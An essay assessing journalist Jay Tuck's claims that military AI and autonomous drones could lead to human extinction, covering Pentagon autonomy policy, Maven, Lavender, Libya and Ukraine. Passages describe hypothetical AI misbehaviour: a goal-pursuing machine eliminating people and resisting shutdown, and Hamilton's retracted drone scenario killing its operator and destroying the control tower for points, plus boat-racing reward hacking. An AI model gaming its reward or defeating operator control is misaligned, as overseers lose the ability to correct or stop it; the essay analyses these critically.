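# Jay Tuck on military AI, drones and autonomous weapons as a path to catastrophe

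## Jay Tuck's career and the debate on autonomous weapons before 2016

Jay Tuck, born in New York in 1945, is an American journalist who spent most of his career at ARD, Germany's federation of regional public broadcasters. He warns that people are handing more and more decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), including the decision to kill, and that the technology could eventually destroy humanity.

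He set out that warning in the book *Evolution ohne uns* ("Evolution without us", 2016) and in a TEDx talk in Hamburg. The warning combines three dangers that call for different evidence. A weapon can kill the wrong people. Competing armies can give up human control faster than they would without rivals. And a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, could wipe out humanity. Many of Tuck's examples come from the military, so it matters whether he reports them correctly and how far facts about drones can support a conclusion about human extinction. His career bears mostly on the accuracy of his reporting.

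### Reporter, editor, war correspondent

The fullest account of Tuck's career is his own curriculum vitae, on the website of Airtime Dubai, the media company he founded in the United Arab Emirates. According to it, he began freelancing in Germany in 1971 and became a staff reporter in 1975, working for the investigative programmes *Panorama* and *Monitor*. Norddeutscher Rundfunk (NDR), the ARD station in Hamburg, produces *Panorama*. His subjects included organised crime, espionage, pollution and police corruption. In 1989 he became foreign editor of *Tagesthemen*, ARD's late-evening news programme, where he assigned and kept in contact with 42 correspondents. From 1996 to 2003 he was its executive news editor, responsible for what went on air (other biographies call the post executive producer or news director). He also lists coverage of both Gulf Wars. During the first, he says, he reported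 from Saudi Arabia and travelled into Kuwait with the first convoy after its liberation, coming under fire repeatedly.

Tuck's biographies agree on the outline of his career but differ on dates. The CV puts his second Gulf War in 2002, though the American-led invasion of Iraq began in March 2003. London Speaker Bureau Asia's *Jay Tuck* dates his promotion to executive news editor to 1990 and his retirement to 2004, while Filmvoices' *Jay's Biography*, on the site where he offers his voice for commercials, puts his retirement in 2005. People misremember their own careers, and these discrepancies give little reason to doubt that he held the jobs, but they do show how much of the record comes from Tuck himself. Antioch College has first-hand knowledge of his bachelor's degree in economics, which it mentions in *Alumnus to Lead Symposium Exploring Artificial Intelligence* (2019), but that article's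 lines on *Tagesthemen* and Iraq closely resemble the text his agencies use.

Tuck's first book, *High-tech espionage* (St. Martin's Press, New York, 1986), has better outside support. It describes how the Soviet Union obtained Western technology that NATO countries had forbidden their firms to sell. Kirkus Reviews' *High-Tech Espionage* (1986), a review of the book, called it temperate and meticulously researched. Tuck documented eight smuggling cases and, according to the reviewer, had helped to break one of them. The buyer was Directorate T, the KGB branch that specialised in stealing technology. In one case, computers shipped from Boston with papers for West Germany turned up in Bulgaria. James R. Kuhlman, a librarian at the University of Georgia, was less enthusiastic. In a review that survives on a book-swapping site as Tauschticket's *High tech Espionage*, he found the book readable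 and very similar to *Techno-Bandits*, published two years earlier.

Tuck described CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their export controls, as a "toothless watchdog" that many Europeans wanted to keep weak for the sake of business, and he had little faith that the Reagan administration would stop the flow. Thirty years later he returned to the idea that dangerous technology moves faster than the officials who should control it, this time writing about AI instead of computers. He told the Ohio radio station WYSO (2019) that he had first planned a book on big data, but turned it into one on AI after finding that other writers were quicker.

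The speakers' agencies claim more than the CV does. Premium Speakers and London Speaker Bureau's *Jay Tuck* both state that he "has" or "holds" military clearances in eight countries, but neither names the countries, the level of clearance or the authority that granted it. The CV lists no clearance, though it includes details as minor as his keyboard macros and marathons. The agencies may mean the accreditation that armies give to reporters who travel with them, which gives access to a place rather than to secrets. The same two agencies add reporting from Ukraine and from the aircraft carrier USS Truman in wartime. They also say that *High-Tech Espionage* appeared in fourteen countries, while the CV lists publishers in six. His job title is also inflated. He was executive news editor of one programme, but CSA's *Jay Tuck* calls him "Executive Director at ARD". He is also billed as a "US defence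 expert" and an "AI Expert".

Tuck himself told WYSO, "I'm a journalist," and pointed to the 365 footnotes in his book. He has done no AI research, and the nearest his CV comes to computing is adapting newsroom software for German broadcasters between 1989 and 1995. A reporter with his background is well placed to get a drone pilot to talk, to find a Pentagon planning document and quote it accurately, and to notice when soldiers use a weapon differently from the way its maker advertises it. That background doesn't equip him to judge whether software can do what its sponsors hope, or how a system that learns from data will behave once it is far more capable than today's. An AI researcher can say more about those questions, but has no special insight into what generals will buy or what a government will permit.

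Tuck told the station that an AI system can digest 200 million pages of information in three seconds, which is one of his favourite figures. It probably comes from IBM's publicity for Watson, its quiz-playing computer of 2011, which searched a library of about that size in about that time. But IBM's engineers had loaded and indexed the library beforehand, and looking something up in an index is much easier than reading the books. A reporter who checks only that IBM published the number will miss this difference.

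### How much the human does

In the same interview Tuck described a drone pilot who sits in a container in New Mexico and kills Taliban fighters in Afghanistan. Suppose the pilot's drone is circling over a road and a truck comes into view.

In the kind of strike Tuck had in mind, the crew in New Mexico pilot the drone over a satellite link. They watch the truck on a screen, decide that the men in it are fighters and launch a missile. Software keeps the drone's wings level and the missile follows a laser spot that one of the crew holds on the truck, but people make all the important decisions.

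Software could also search the video for suspicious vehicles and draw a box around this one. If the missile isn't fired until the pilot approves the shot, there is still a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve each attack before it happens. The ordinary remotely piloted strike also meets that description. So the phrase covers cases ranging from a crew that has watched a house for days to an operator who has a few seconds to agree with a box on a screen.

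With a human on the loop, the drone picks the truck and attacks it unless the pilot, who is watching, stops it. If the pilot is slow, or the satellite link drops at the wrong moment, the drone fires. Some air defences have worked like this for decades, because an incoming missile leaves little time for a person to approve a response. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the second of Tuck's wars, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that the batteries were largely automatic and that the Army had trained the crews to trust the software.

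An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, someone in New Mexico sends a drone to a stretch of road with a description of what to attack, such as pickup trucks with a mounted gun, and the drone searches, chooses and fires without anyone having to watch. Strictly, a drone with a human on the loop is also autonomous, since its supervisor can stop an attack but doesn't have to do anything for it to happen. In both cases, people still decide where the drone goes, for how long and what counts as a target, but they do so before they know which truck will come down the road or who will be in it.

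### What the Pentagon's rule required

In November 2012 the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its first general policy on autonomy in weapons. It defined autonomous weapon systems much as above and included supervised ones. Above all, it required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers had to test such weapons under realistic conditions and keep the chance of an unintended attack low. The directive also prohibited a drone whose targets a human was supposed to select from selecting its own if it lost its satellite link.

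The directive required three senior officials (the heads of policy and of acquisition, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff) to approve the more worrying autonomous weapons before formal development began and again before troops received them. The deputy secretary of defense could waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons were exempt, including supervised systems that defended a base or ship against sudden attack, provided they did not select people as targets.

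So the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. Tuck, however, told WYSO that American law "requires that a human being is in the decision loop", and that many drones already carry software that could make the kill decision but stays switched off because using it would be illegal. His legal claim is wrong in two ways. The directive is a department policy, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress, and "appropriate levels" of judgment might in some circumstances mean a judgment that a commander made hours earlier. The mistake weakens Tuck's own case, because he describes a legal barrier that the Pentagon would like to remove, when the Pentagon already had an approval procedure that it could use or waive.

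The department revised the directive in January 2023. The new text kept the standard of human judgment and the two-stage review but changed some of the reviewing officials. It also added the department's ethical principles for AI and set up a working group to advise on the reviews. The revision did not clarify the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment," which still had no clear definition in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

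The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill in June 2026. The draft would write the 2023 review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires in practice: operators who can supervise the weapon and break off its attack, a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, and records of how it selected its targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association nevertheless reads the draft as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. It also points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut by two-thirds the testing office that is supposed to check whether these weapons work.

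Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the Pentagon's definitions over replacing them. Meanwhile, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new four-star headquarters for drones and other unmanned systems in initial operation by October 2027.

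### The campaign and the letter

Two days before the Pentagon issued its directive in 2012, Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. In April 2013, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London to demand the same ban. The campaigners argued that software could not reliably tell a fighter from a civilian or weigh civilian deaths against a military gain. They also argued that it would be unclear who was responsible for an unlawful killing, and that a machine should not decide whether a person lives or dies, even if it decided well. Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014.

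Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had been arguing nearly the opposite. A robot has no fear for its life and so doesn't need to shoot first when in doubt, and Arkin thought that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman added in 2013, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that automation would arrive in steps too small for a ban to catch. Part of this disagreement is about how often a machine and a frightened young soldier would each choose the wrong target, which nobody knew in 2013. Better software could settle that part in Arkin's favour, but it could not answer the campaigners' last argument, which does not depend on error rates.

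Despite his reputation, Tuck is closer to Arkin than to the campaigners on two points. He told WYSO that Predator and Reaper drones can hit a single truck, whereas Second World War bombers wiped out a village, and that a human is not much better than a machine at making the kill decision.

AI researchers collectively joined the debate on 28 July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, released their open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. They held that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, and that a global arms race was virtually inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead with them. They argued that because such weapons need no rare materials, they would become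 cheap and ubiquitous, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. The signatories therefore called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

This argument would hold even if the weapons never made a mistake, because a warlord bent on ethnic cleansing would want a drone that finds exactly the people it is told to find. The argument is weakest on enforcement. Evan Ackerman objected in *IEEE Spectrum* within days that no letter or treaty could keep people from building armed robots when the technology was becoming so cheap and easy to get. Russell and two other signatories, Max Tegmark and Toby Walsh, replied that a ban did not have to stop every hobbyist, because the danger lay in mass production, and factories are easier to stop than people building weapons at home.

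The letter explicitly excluded remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions, such as those flown from New Mexico. This exclusion covered most of the drone strikes then in the news. The letter's argument also did not involve superintelligence, a concern addressed in other works, most notably Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The Future of Life Institute had published a separate open letter on AI safety in general in January 2015.

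## The warning in "Evolution ohne uns" and the Hamburg talk, 2016 and 2017

Plassen, a publisher in Kulmbach, Bavaria, released *Evolution ohne uns* in 2016, a year after the AI researchers' letter. Tuck was the main author of the 336-page book, and the journalist Armin Fuhrer contributed. The book's subtitle is a question about whether artificial intelligence will kill us, while Tuck's Hamburg talk, *Artificial intelligence*, has the subtitle "it will kill us". The recording went online on 31 January 2017, according to IslamiCity's repost, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Tuck gave the talk at TEDxHamburgSalon, a local event. TED, the American conference organisation, licenses its format to such events but lets the local organisers choose the speakers, so the TED name doesn't mean that TED's own editors had checked what Tuck said.

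According to the description of the talk, Tuck researched the book at US drone bases, the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and AI research institutions. Antioch College adds that the work took three years and included interviews with drone pilots, futurists and Silicon Valley specialists. A photograph documents at least one of the base visits. Published with *KI*, an article in the German IT managers' magazine CIO, it shows Tuck with a "killer drone" at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, where the Air Force trains drone crews. AI Speakers Agency, which offers Tuck for bookings, advertises "exclusive access to classified intelligence", but Tuck's own account mentions only intelligence sources, which most reporters on security matters have.

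### The argument in five steps

Tuck's case is easiest to follow in his own words in two places, the interview with WYSO and a lecture he gave in Dayton, Ohio, a few days later. Both date from July 2019, so details may differ from the book. The main line probably doesn't, because Antioch College's *Symposium on Artificial Intelligence Led by Jay Tuck ’68* (2019), a report on the lecture, sends readers to the Hamburg recording if they want to see the presentation. Put in order, the argument goes like this:

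1. AI is "software that writes itself". People wrote the older kind of program and could control it, whereas an AI system learns from huge quantities of data with no programmer at the keyboard.
2. People can't keep up with it. AI is "1,000 times smarter" than humans, moves 100,000 times as fast as they think and digests information a million times faster.
3. Because the machines are so good at their work, people hand them more decisions every day, in finance, medicine, government and the military, and will never get those decisions back.
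4. Armed forces are giving them weapons as well. Technology companies, defence contractors and the US government build robots together, and the Pentagon wants machines to make the decision to kill.
5. A machine needs no hatred to turn on people. It only has to pursue a goal and find that people are in the way.

### Learning, speed and control

Suppose engineers want software that finds trucks in drone video. They write a program containing a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and they collect pictures in which people have marked the trucks. The network guesses where the trucks are, and the program calculates an error, L, from the wrong guesses. It then changes every weight w slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller:

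new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is how fast the error grows as that weight grows, and η is a small step size that the engineers choose. After many thousands of rounds, the network can find trucks in pictures it has never processed. Nobody wrote a rule for recognising a truck, and it is hard to work one out from the weights. Tuck's slogan is accurate to that extent, and this is a serious problem for anyone who has to certify a weapon. But people wrote the training program, picked the pictures and defined the error, and they normally freeze the weights before the software goes into use. A truck finder of 2016 did not give itself a new purpose. Tuck knows roughly how this works (he told WYSO "They call it training"), but an audience that hears only "software that writes itself" will imagine software with much more freedom.

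"1,000 times smarter" has no clear meaning, because intelligence has no unit of measurement. Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, made a related point in *Artificial Intelligence*, a public conversation published by the Carnegie Council in 2016. He said that many AI systems far exceed human abilities, but that it isn't clear what human intelligence is, or that the techniques behind these systems have anything to do with how people think. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, could not have played draughts. Beating humans by a wide margin at one task, or at a hundred separate tasks, doesn't amount to superior general intelligence. Tuck's multipliers don't show that such an intelligence exists or when it will, though it is reasonable to worry that it might one day.

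The speed figures matter more, because a fast system can do damage before anyone understands what is happening, even if it isn't clever. Tuck's favourite civilian example is the stock exchange, where programs that watch millions of events have emptied the trading floor and, he says, decide wisely. They decided badly on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs sold to one another, and the Dow Jones index briefly lost about nine per cent. The crash supports Tuck's point that people can't follow, but the response to it counts against his claim that responsibility never comes back. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, prices began to recover, and regulators later imposed similar pauses on individual shares. People lost control for some minutes, then regained part of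 it by changing the rules. Regaining control is harder when a rival army would gain from the pause, and hardest if the system itself can resist, but each of those is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

Most of his other civilian examples are positive. He told WYSO that AI will find causes of cancer in data on whole populations, and that the LettuceBot can treat a field plant by plant with a thimbleful of chemicals where farmers now use truckloads. He also said that radiology is "basically a profession that you don't need anymore", which mistakes one task, reading scans, for the whole job. In Dayton he added a darker example, facial recognition that tracks the movements of thousands of people at once.

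### Four military examples

Tuck's central example is the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper. In 2016 a Reaper could hold its course and follow a stored route, and it could fly a preset path if it lost its satellite link. Its camera could keep a vehicle centred once the operator had marked it. Air Force crews near the runway still landed it by hand, and a person chose what it followed and decided whether to fire. Scientific American's *Could Drones Make the Decision to Kill on Their Own?*, a blog post about a 2013 talk, likewise describes American drones as needing a person to make the decision to fire.

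Tuck claimed that many drones already carried switched-off software for the kill decision. In a weak sense this is almost trivial, because an engineer could connect the camera's tracker to the missile release, and the drone would then fire at whatever it was tracking. But the public record doesn't support the stronger claim that the software could pick out an enemy fighter and judge whether to attack. In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to obtain software that could only spot and label people and vehicles in drone video, which would have been an odd priority if its armed drones could already choose their own targets. More capable software may have existed in secret, and outsiders couldn't rule it out, but that possibility gives them no reason to believe the claim.

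The best documented case of a dormant capability is the original Brimstone, a British missile. Carried by Royal Air Force jets, it could search an area with its own radar and attack the armoured vehicles it found. British rules for Afghanistan required a person to control each attack, so the RAF added a laser seeker that let the crew point at the target. This is close to what Tuck described, a weapon with more autonomy than its owner permits, though the missile identified targets only by matching radar echoes to the shape of a vehicle.

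Tuck also said that the Pentagon had stated "explicitly", in many documents that he published, that it wants machines to make the kill decision. A good part of the record supports him. The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047* expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and expected AI to let aircraft make combat decisions without necessarily needing human input. But the same plan said that political and military leaders would have to settle the legal and ethical questions before machines could make lethal decisions. In March 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, but added that it might reconsider if a rival did. So the planners wanted to keep the option open, and some of them clearly expected to use it. Calling this a settled goal of the whole department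 is an overstatement, though a smaller one than Tuck's critics might assume.

According to Tuck, the Air Force Research Laboratory at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, near Dayton, was developing drones the size of mosquitoes, or smaller, that could "go in and knock out a sniper". He presented a research ambition as if engineers were close to a working weapon. The laboratory did study tiny aircraft and had an indoor space for flying them. Around 2009 it also released an animated film that imagined very small drones attacking people. Real machines were far less advanced than those in the film. In 2016 Harvard's RoboBee, among the smallest flying robots, weighed about 80 milligrams, about thirty times as much as a mosquito, and drew its power through a wire because no battery was light enough. The Black Hornet, a small helicopter that British soldiers had used in Afghanistan, was about ten centimetres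 long and carried a camera. A drone the size of a mosquito has hardly any room for a battery, let alone a weapon and a computer able to recognise a sniper.

Tuck was mostly right when he told the station that some missiles can kill the driver of a truck and hurt nobody else. He was probably thinking of the R9X, a version of the American Hellfire missile with blades in place of an explosive warhead. *The Wall Street Journal* had revealed it two months earlier, so the example is later than the book. It also involves precision under human control, since a person chooses the target and guides the missile.

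Precise weapons still kill civilians when the people choosing the targets are wrong. In February 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada watched three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for hours and mistook the passengers for fighters. American helicopters then attacked and killed as many as 23 civilians. The weapons hit what the crews aimed at, and an Army investigation blamed the drone crew's inaccurate reporting, among other failures. The attack gives some support to Tuck's remark that a human isn't much better than a machine at the kill decision. But that is an argument about weapons that kill the wrong people, and it would hold even if no one ever built a superintelligence.

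### What a drone can show about a superintelligence

None of the weapons in these examples had general intelligence or a goal of its own, so a reader could fairly ask why an argument about human extinction includes them.

One way to test this is with Bayes' rule, which describes how much an observation should change a belief. The odds on a hypothesis after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of how likely the observation was if the hypothesis is true to how likely it was if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that people will build a superintelligence that will turn on them, and the observation is that armies fly armed drones with narrow software. Armies would want such drones in either case, because they can kill enemies without risking pilots. The ratio is therefore close to one, and the drones should hardly change anyone's estimate.

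The LettuceBot, one of Tuck's own examples, uses cameras to examine young lettuces as a tractor pulls it along. Its software identifies the ones that are too close together and kills them with a spray. Like an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action, but nobody fears that it will attack the farmer. A machine's autonomy depends on which decisions people leave to it, and people can leave a lethal decision to a very stupid machine.

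The drones are better evidence for Tuck's claim that people will keep handing decisions over. The novelist Daniel Suarez made that case more carefully than Tuck in the 2013 talk that Scientific American had featured. According to the transcript on DigitalCast, Suarez argued that drones were producing more video than people could watch, with 71 hours in 2004 and 300,000 hours in 2011. (The first figure must count only some of the video, since the Predators already flew thousands of hours a year.) Software would have to search it, and soon "drones will tell humans what to look at". Analysts would rely on the software because they are short of time. This requires no superior intelligence, and no one has to decide to give up control. The crew still approves each attack, but the software has already influenced their decision by selecting what they see. If armies accept this from crude software,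 they will probably accept more from better software, which is relevant to worries about a superintelligence.

Tuck uses an environmental example, not a military one, to explain why a machine might want people gone. He told WYSO that software has "no feeling" and no fear of death, and just tries to do its job. But if that job is keeping the environment clean, he said, it will soon work out that people drive the SUVs and dirty the water. In its description of the 2021 edition of *Evolution ohne uns*, the publisher says more generally that a computer intelligence carrying out preprogrammed goals might regard humans as a disruptive factor and act accordingly.

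This is the strongest part of his case. It was already familiar in AI safety from Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and from Bostrom. If a machine always takes the action that maximizes the expected cleanliness of the environment, people matter to it only through their effect on cleanliness. If removing them raises expected cleanliness even slightly, the machine will prefer to remove them, even without malice. It will also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because a machine that is off cleans nothing. Adding human welfare to its goal helps only if the designers can define welfare properly, and Stuart Russell warned in 2014 that a system will often push whatever its designers left out of the goal to an extreme.

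A machine clever enough to defeat humanity would probably understand that its makers wanted clean rivers and living children. But understanding this wouldn't make the machine pursue it if the goal they actually gave it was C. The story is more open to the objection that it assumes a great deal. The machine must care about the state of the whole world, understand people well enough to plan against them, and have the means to carry out its plan and defeat everyone who tries to stop it. A Reaper's software met none of these conditions in 2016. The weapons could at most supply the means, and a superintelligence with a reason to use them might well find others. So the argument about goals doesn't depend on the drones, and they lend it almost no support, but a listener who hears about both in the same talk can easily conclude that the drones prove the argument.

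Tuck's title also links them through the idea of evolution. There is "no guarantee that we will always be Darwin's Darling", he says in WVXU's *Artificial intelligence will kill us all writer and speaker says* (2019), a Cincinnati radio station's announcement of an interview with him. The comparison is a fair reminder that cleverer species have displaced others, but as an account of how weapons develop it leaves out the buyers. A new drone model appears because an official signed a contract for it. HIIG's *Forget the killing machine*, an essay from a Berlin research institute about a 2026 *Spiegel* cover on "deadly intelligence", objects to treating AI systems as a force of nature, since people develop them, deploy them and answer for them. That is a good description of a drone, but it wouldn't settle the matter for a system that could keep its makers from correcting it. The dispute is over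 whether anyone will build such a system.

### The remedy, and the audience

Tuck admits he has little to offer as a solution. He told WYSO that his publisher wanted some good news at the end of the book, and "the best thing I could come up with was control within the industry". He has no confidence in legislators, who he thinks are too slow and know too little. He hopes AI engineers will sound the alarm as the atomic scientists did. In his telling, those scientists had no idea what they were doing until the bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki and "millions" died.

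Tuck's history is wrong, and the correct history weakens his case for control within the industry. The two bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, by the usual estimates. In June 1945, two months before Hiroshima, scientists in the project's Chicago laboratory warned the government in the Franck Report that using the bomb without warning could start a nuclear arms race. The government used it anyway. Later limits on nuclear weapons came through treaties between states, which scientists helped to bring about but could not have imposed. Control within the industry looks weaker still if, as Tuck himself argues, technology companies are building robots together with the Pentagon, because a company that refuses a contract on principle can lose it to another that accepts.

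The talk still found a large audience. CSA, one of the agencies that represent Tuck, reported 1.5 million views early on, WVXU reported more than 2.7 million by July 2019, and London Speaker Bureau now puts the figure above five million. London Speaker Bureau also calls the book a bestseller in Germany and says it has appeared in China. The praise the agencies print comes mostly from organisations that sound like clients, including an asset manager that said "humor did not come up short". It is little evidence of whether the argument is sound.

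According to London Speaker Bureau, the German defence ministry bought 10,000 copies of the book to distribute to the troops. Speakers Associates, another agency, gives the same number but says they were for officers, and concludes that the German defence establishment treats Tuck's framing as "a serious internal reference". Neither agency gives a date or cites the ministry. A purchase of some kind is plausible, since Antioch College lists an academy of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, among the places where Tuck has spoken. But the ministry could have bought the book for soldiers to debate, and a bulk order wouldn't show that anyone there had checked its claims about drones.

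## Military AI in use and Tuck's second book, 2017 to 2026

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017, began with software that drew boxes around people and vehicles in drone video for an analyst to interpret. Protests by Google's staff led the company not to renew its contract for the project. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later built the much larger Maven Smart System, which also takes in satellite images, radar and other intelligence. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve.

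### From sensor data to a list of targets

If a satellite photographs a wood where an enemy battalion may be hiding, a neural network analyzes the picture and draws boxes around objects, each with a label such as "tank" and a score between 0 and 1. The system drops every box that scores below a threshold someone has set, such as 0.6. With a lower threshold, it finds more tanks but also mislabels more tractors as tanks. The system then looks for other data about the same spot, such as a radio signal from an hour earlier, merges reports that seem to concern one object, and puts a point on a map. It can rank the points by the commander's priorities and suggest which aircraft or gun could reach each one. An officer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

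People therefore set the priorities and approve the attack, while the software largely determines which targets they consider. An officer can reject a tractor that the network has labelled a tank, but is never shown a tank that it missed.

Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly recognised a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time and less than 30 per cent in snow. Maven's attraction was its speed. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in the same year that about twenty people using Maven could match the work of a targeting staff of about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that the corps was aiming for 1,000 decisions on targets an hour. If twenty people shared those decisions equally, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

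Manson's 2026 book on the project draws on more than 200 interviews with insiders and opponents, according to the bookseller Thalia's page *Project Maven*. The reviewer in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* came away from the book "a bit discouraged" about limiting the damage military AI does to the moral norms of war.

The most detailed account of hurried review comes from Gaza. Israel's Lavender system scores people by how closely their data resemble those of known militants. It reportedly identified up to 37,000 potential targets with links to Hamas, according to *Artificial Intelligence's Growing Role in Modern Warfare*, an article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing six intelligence officers, reported that the army knew that about one in ten of the names was wrong, and that officers sometimes spent about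 twenty seconds on a name, mostly to check that the target was a man. If both figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. By the officers' account, a person still approved every attack, but twenty seconds is hardly enough time to discover that the software has confused two men with the same name.

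### An attack in Libya and a simulation that nobody ran

The first widely reported attack attributed to an autonomous weapon, in Libya in 2020, may not have involved one. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts wrote that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys of Khalifa Haftar's troops as they retreated from forces of the Tripoli government. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive and dives onto its target. According to the panel, the weapons' users had programmed them to attack without a data link to an operator.

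Newspapers soon reported that a drone had hunted people on its own. But the panel did not state that anyone had died in an autonomous attack, or publish evidence of how the drones had picked their targets. Wreckage can prove that a Kargu-2 was there, but it can't easily prove that no one had marked the truck on a screen beforehand. STM's chief executive said that an operator had to choose the target, although the company had advertised an autonomous mode. People launched the drones and decided where to send them, but it remains unclear who or what selected the vehicles.

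In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who commanded a US Air Force test unit, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that had attacked its own operator in a simulation. According to the society's first summary, reproduced in *Simulation mit militärischer KI* on the German defence blog Augen geradeaus!, the drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites but needed the operator's permission for each. When the operator refused, "it killed the operator". It lost points for that, so it then destroyed the communication tower the operator used to control it.

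An Air Force spokeswoman denied that any such simulation had taken place. On 2 June the society published a correction in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation, but maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to realise it.

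To illustrate his point, suppose ten missile sites are worth 100 points each and the operator forbids attacks on four of them. A drone that obeys scores 600, while one that kills the operator and bombs all ten scores 1,000. One reader of the blog suggested a penalty of 1,000 points for destroying anything on the drone's own side, which would reduce the disobedient drone's score to zero. But if the designers penalise only the operator's death, the drone can hit the tower and still score 1,000. Training by trial and error favours whichever of the drone's attempts scores best, even if the software doesn't understand what an operator is.

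Another reader objected that a drone able to fire at its operator without permission could also have ignored the operator's refusal to let it fire at its target. Others replied that the engineers might have required permission only for missile sites. That is possible, though simulations are meant to catch such mistakes.

Hamilton's drone follows the same logic as Tuck's machine that removes people to keep the environment clean. For about a day, it seemed to give Tuck's case the example it lacks, a weapon whose software had turned against its operator. After the correction, it was another thought experiment, though a good one, because researchers have watched real programs exploit a badly chosen score. In 2016, an OpenAI program learned to collect points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. But Hamilton's scenario is not evidence that a military drone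 has ever done such a thing.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both armies have used AI in real attacks and on a large scale, mainly for terminal guidance, which steers a drone through the last stretch to its target. A typical attack goes like this:

1. A pilot wearing video goggles flies a small drone by radio and finds, say, a truck.
2. The pilot marks the truck on the screen, and the software stores what that patch of the picture looks like.
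3. In each new video frame, the software searches for the patch that matches best and measures how far it is from where it should be if the drone were on course.
4. It steers to reduce that distance, many times a second, until the drone hits.

The pilot chose the truck, and the software then steered the drone toward it. The pilot can usually break off such an attack while the radio link holds. Once the link fails, nobody can stop the attack, and the tracker may switch to a similar vehicle parked alongside.

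Radio jamming is the main reason to accept this. A jammer drowns the pilot's commands in noise, and radio signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel. In open air, the strength of the noise relative to the commands, when both reach the drone, is

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the drone. If the pilot is 10 kilometres away and the truck carries a jammer of equal power, then at 100 metres from the truck the noise is 10,000 times as strong as the commands. The pilot loses the drone just before it would have hit. Software on board needs no commands for those last seconds. A pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) about a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank: "Without the additional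 guidance, we simply could not hit it." Fibre-optic cable, which the drone unspools behind it, also defeats jamming and keeps the pilot in control, but both sides are working on ways to counter it.

David Kirichenko, who wrote the War Room article, says strike accuracy improved from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent, but gives no source or method. A 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives a similar final figure of 70–80 per cent but a starting figure of only 10–20 per cent. The size of the gain depends heavily on what is being compared, and perhaps on whether drones that fail on the way count as misses. Better crews may also get the better drones. Most importantly, these figures measure whether a drone hits what the pilot marked, not how often the pilot marked the wrong thing.

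Even so, an army would find such a gain hard to refuse. At a 40 per cent hit rate, it uses two and a half drones per hit, or $1,250 if a drone costs $500. Kirichenko says adding AI targeting costs about $25 per drone, so at an 80 per cent hit rate the cost per hit would fall to roughly $656. Cheap software doesn't always achieve this, though. Viktor Sakharchuk, who heads the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, told Kirichenko that poorly trained build-your-own kits flooded the front in 2024 and quickly failed.

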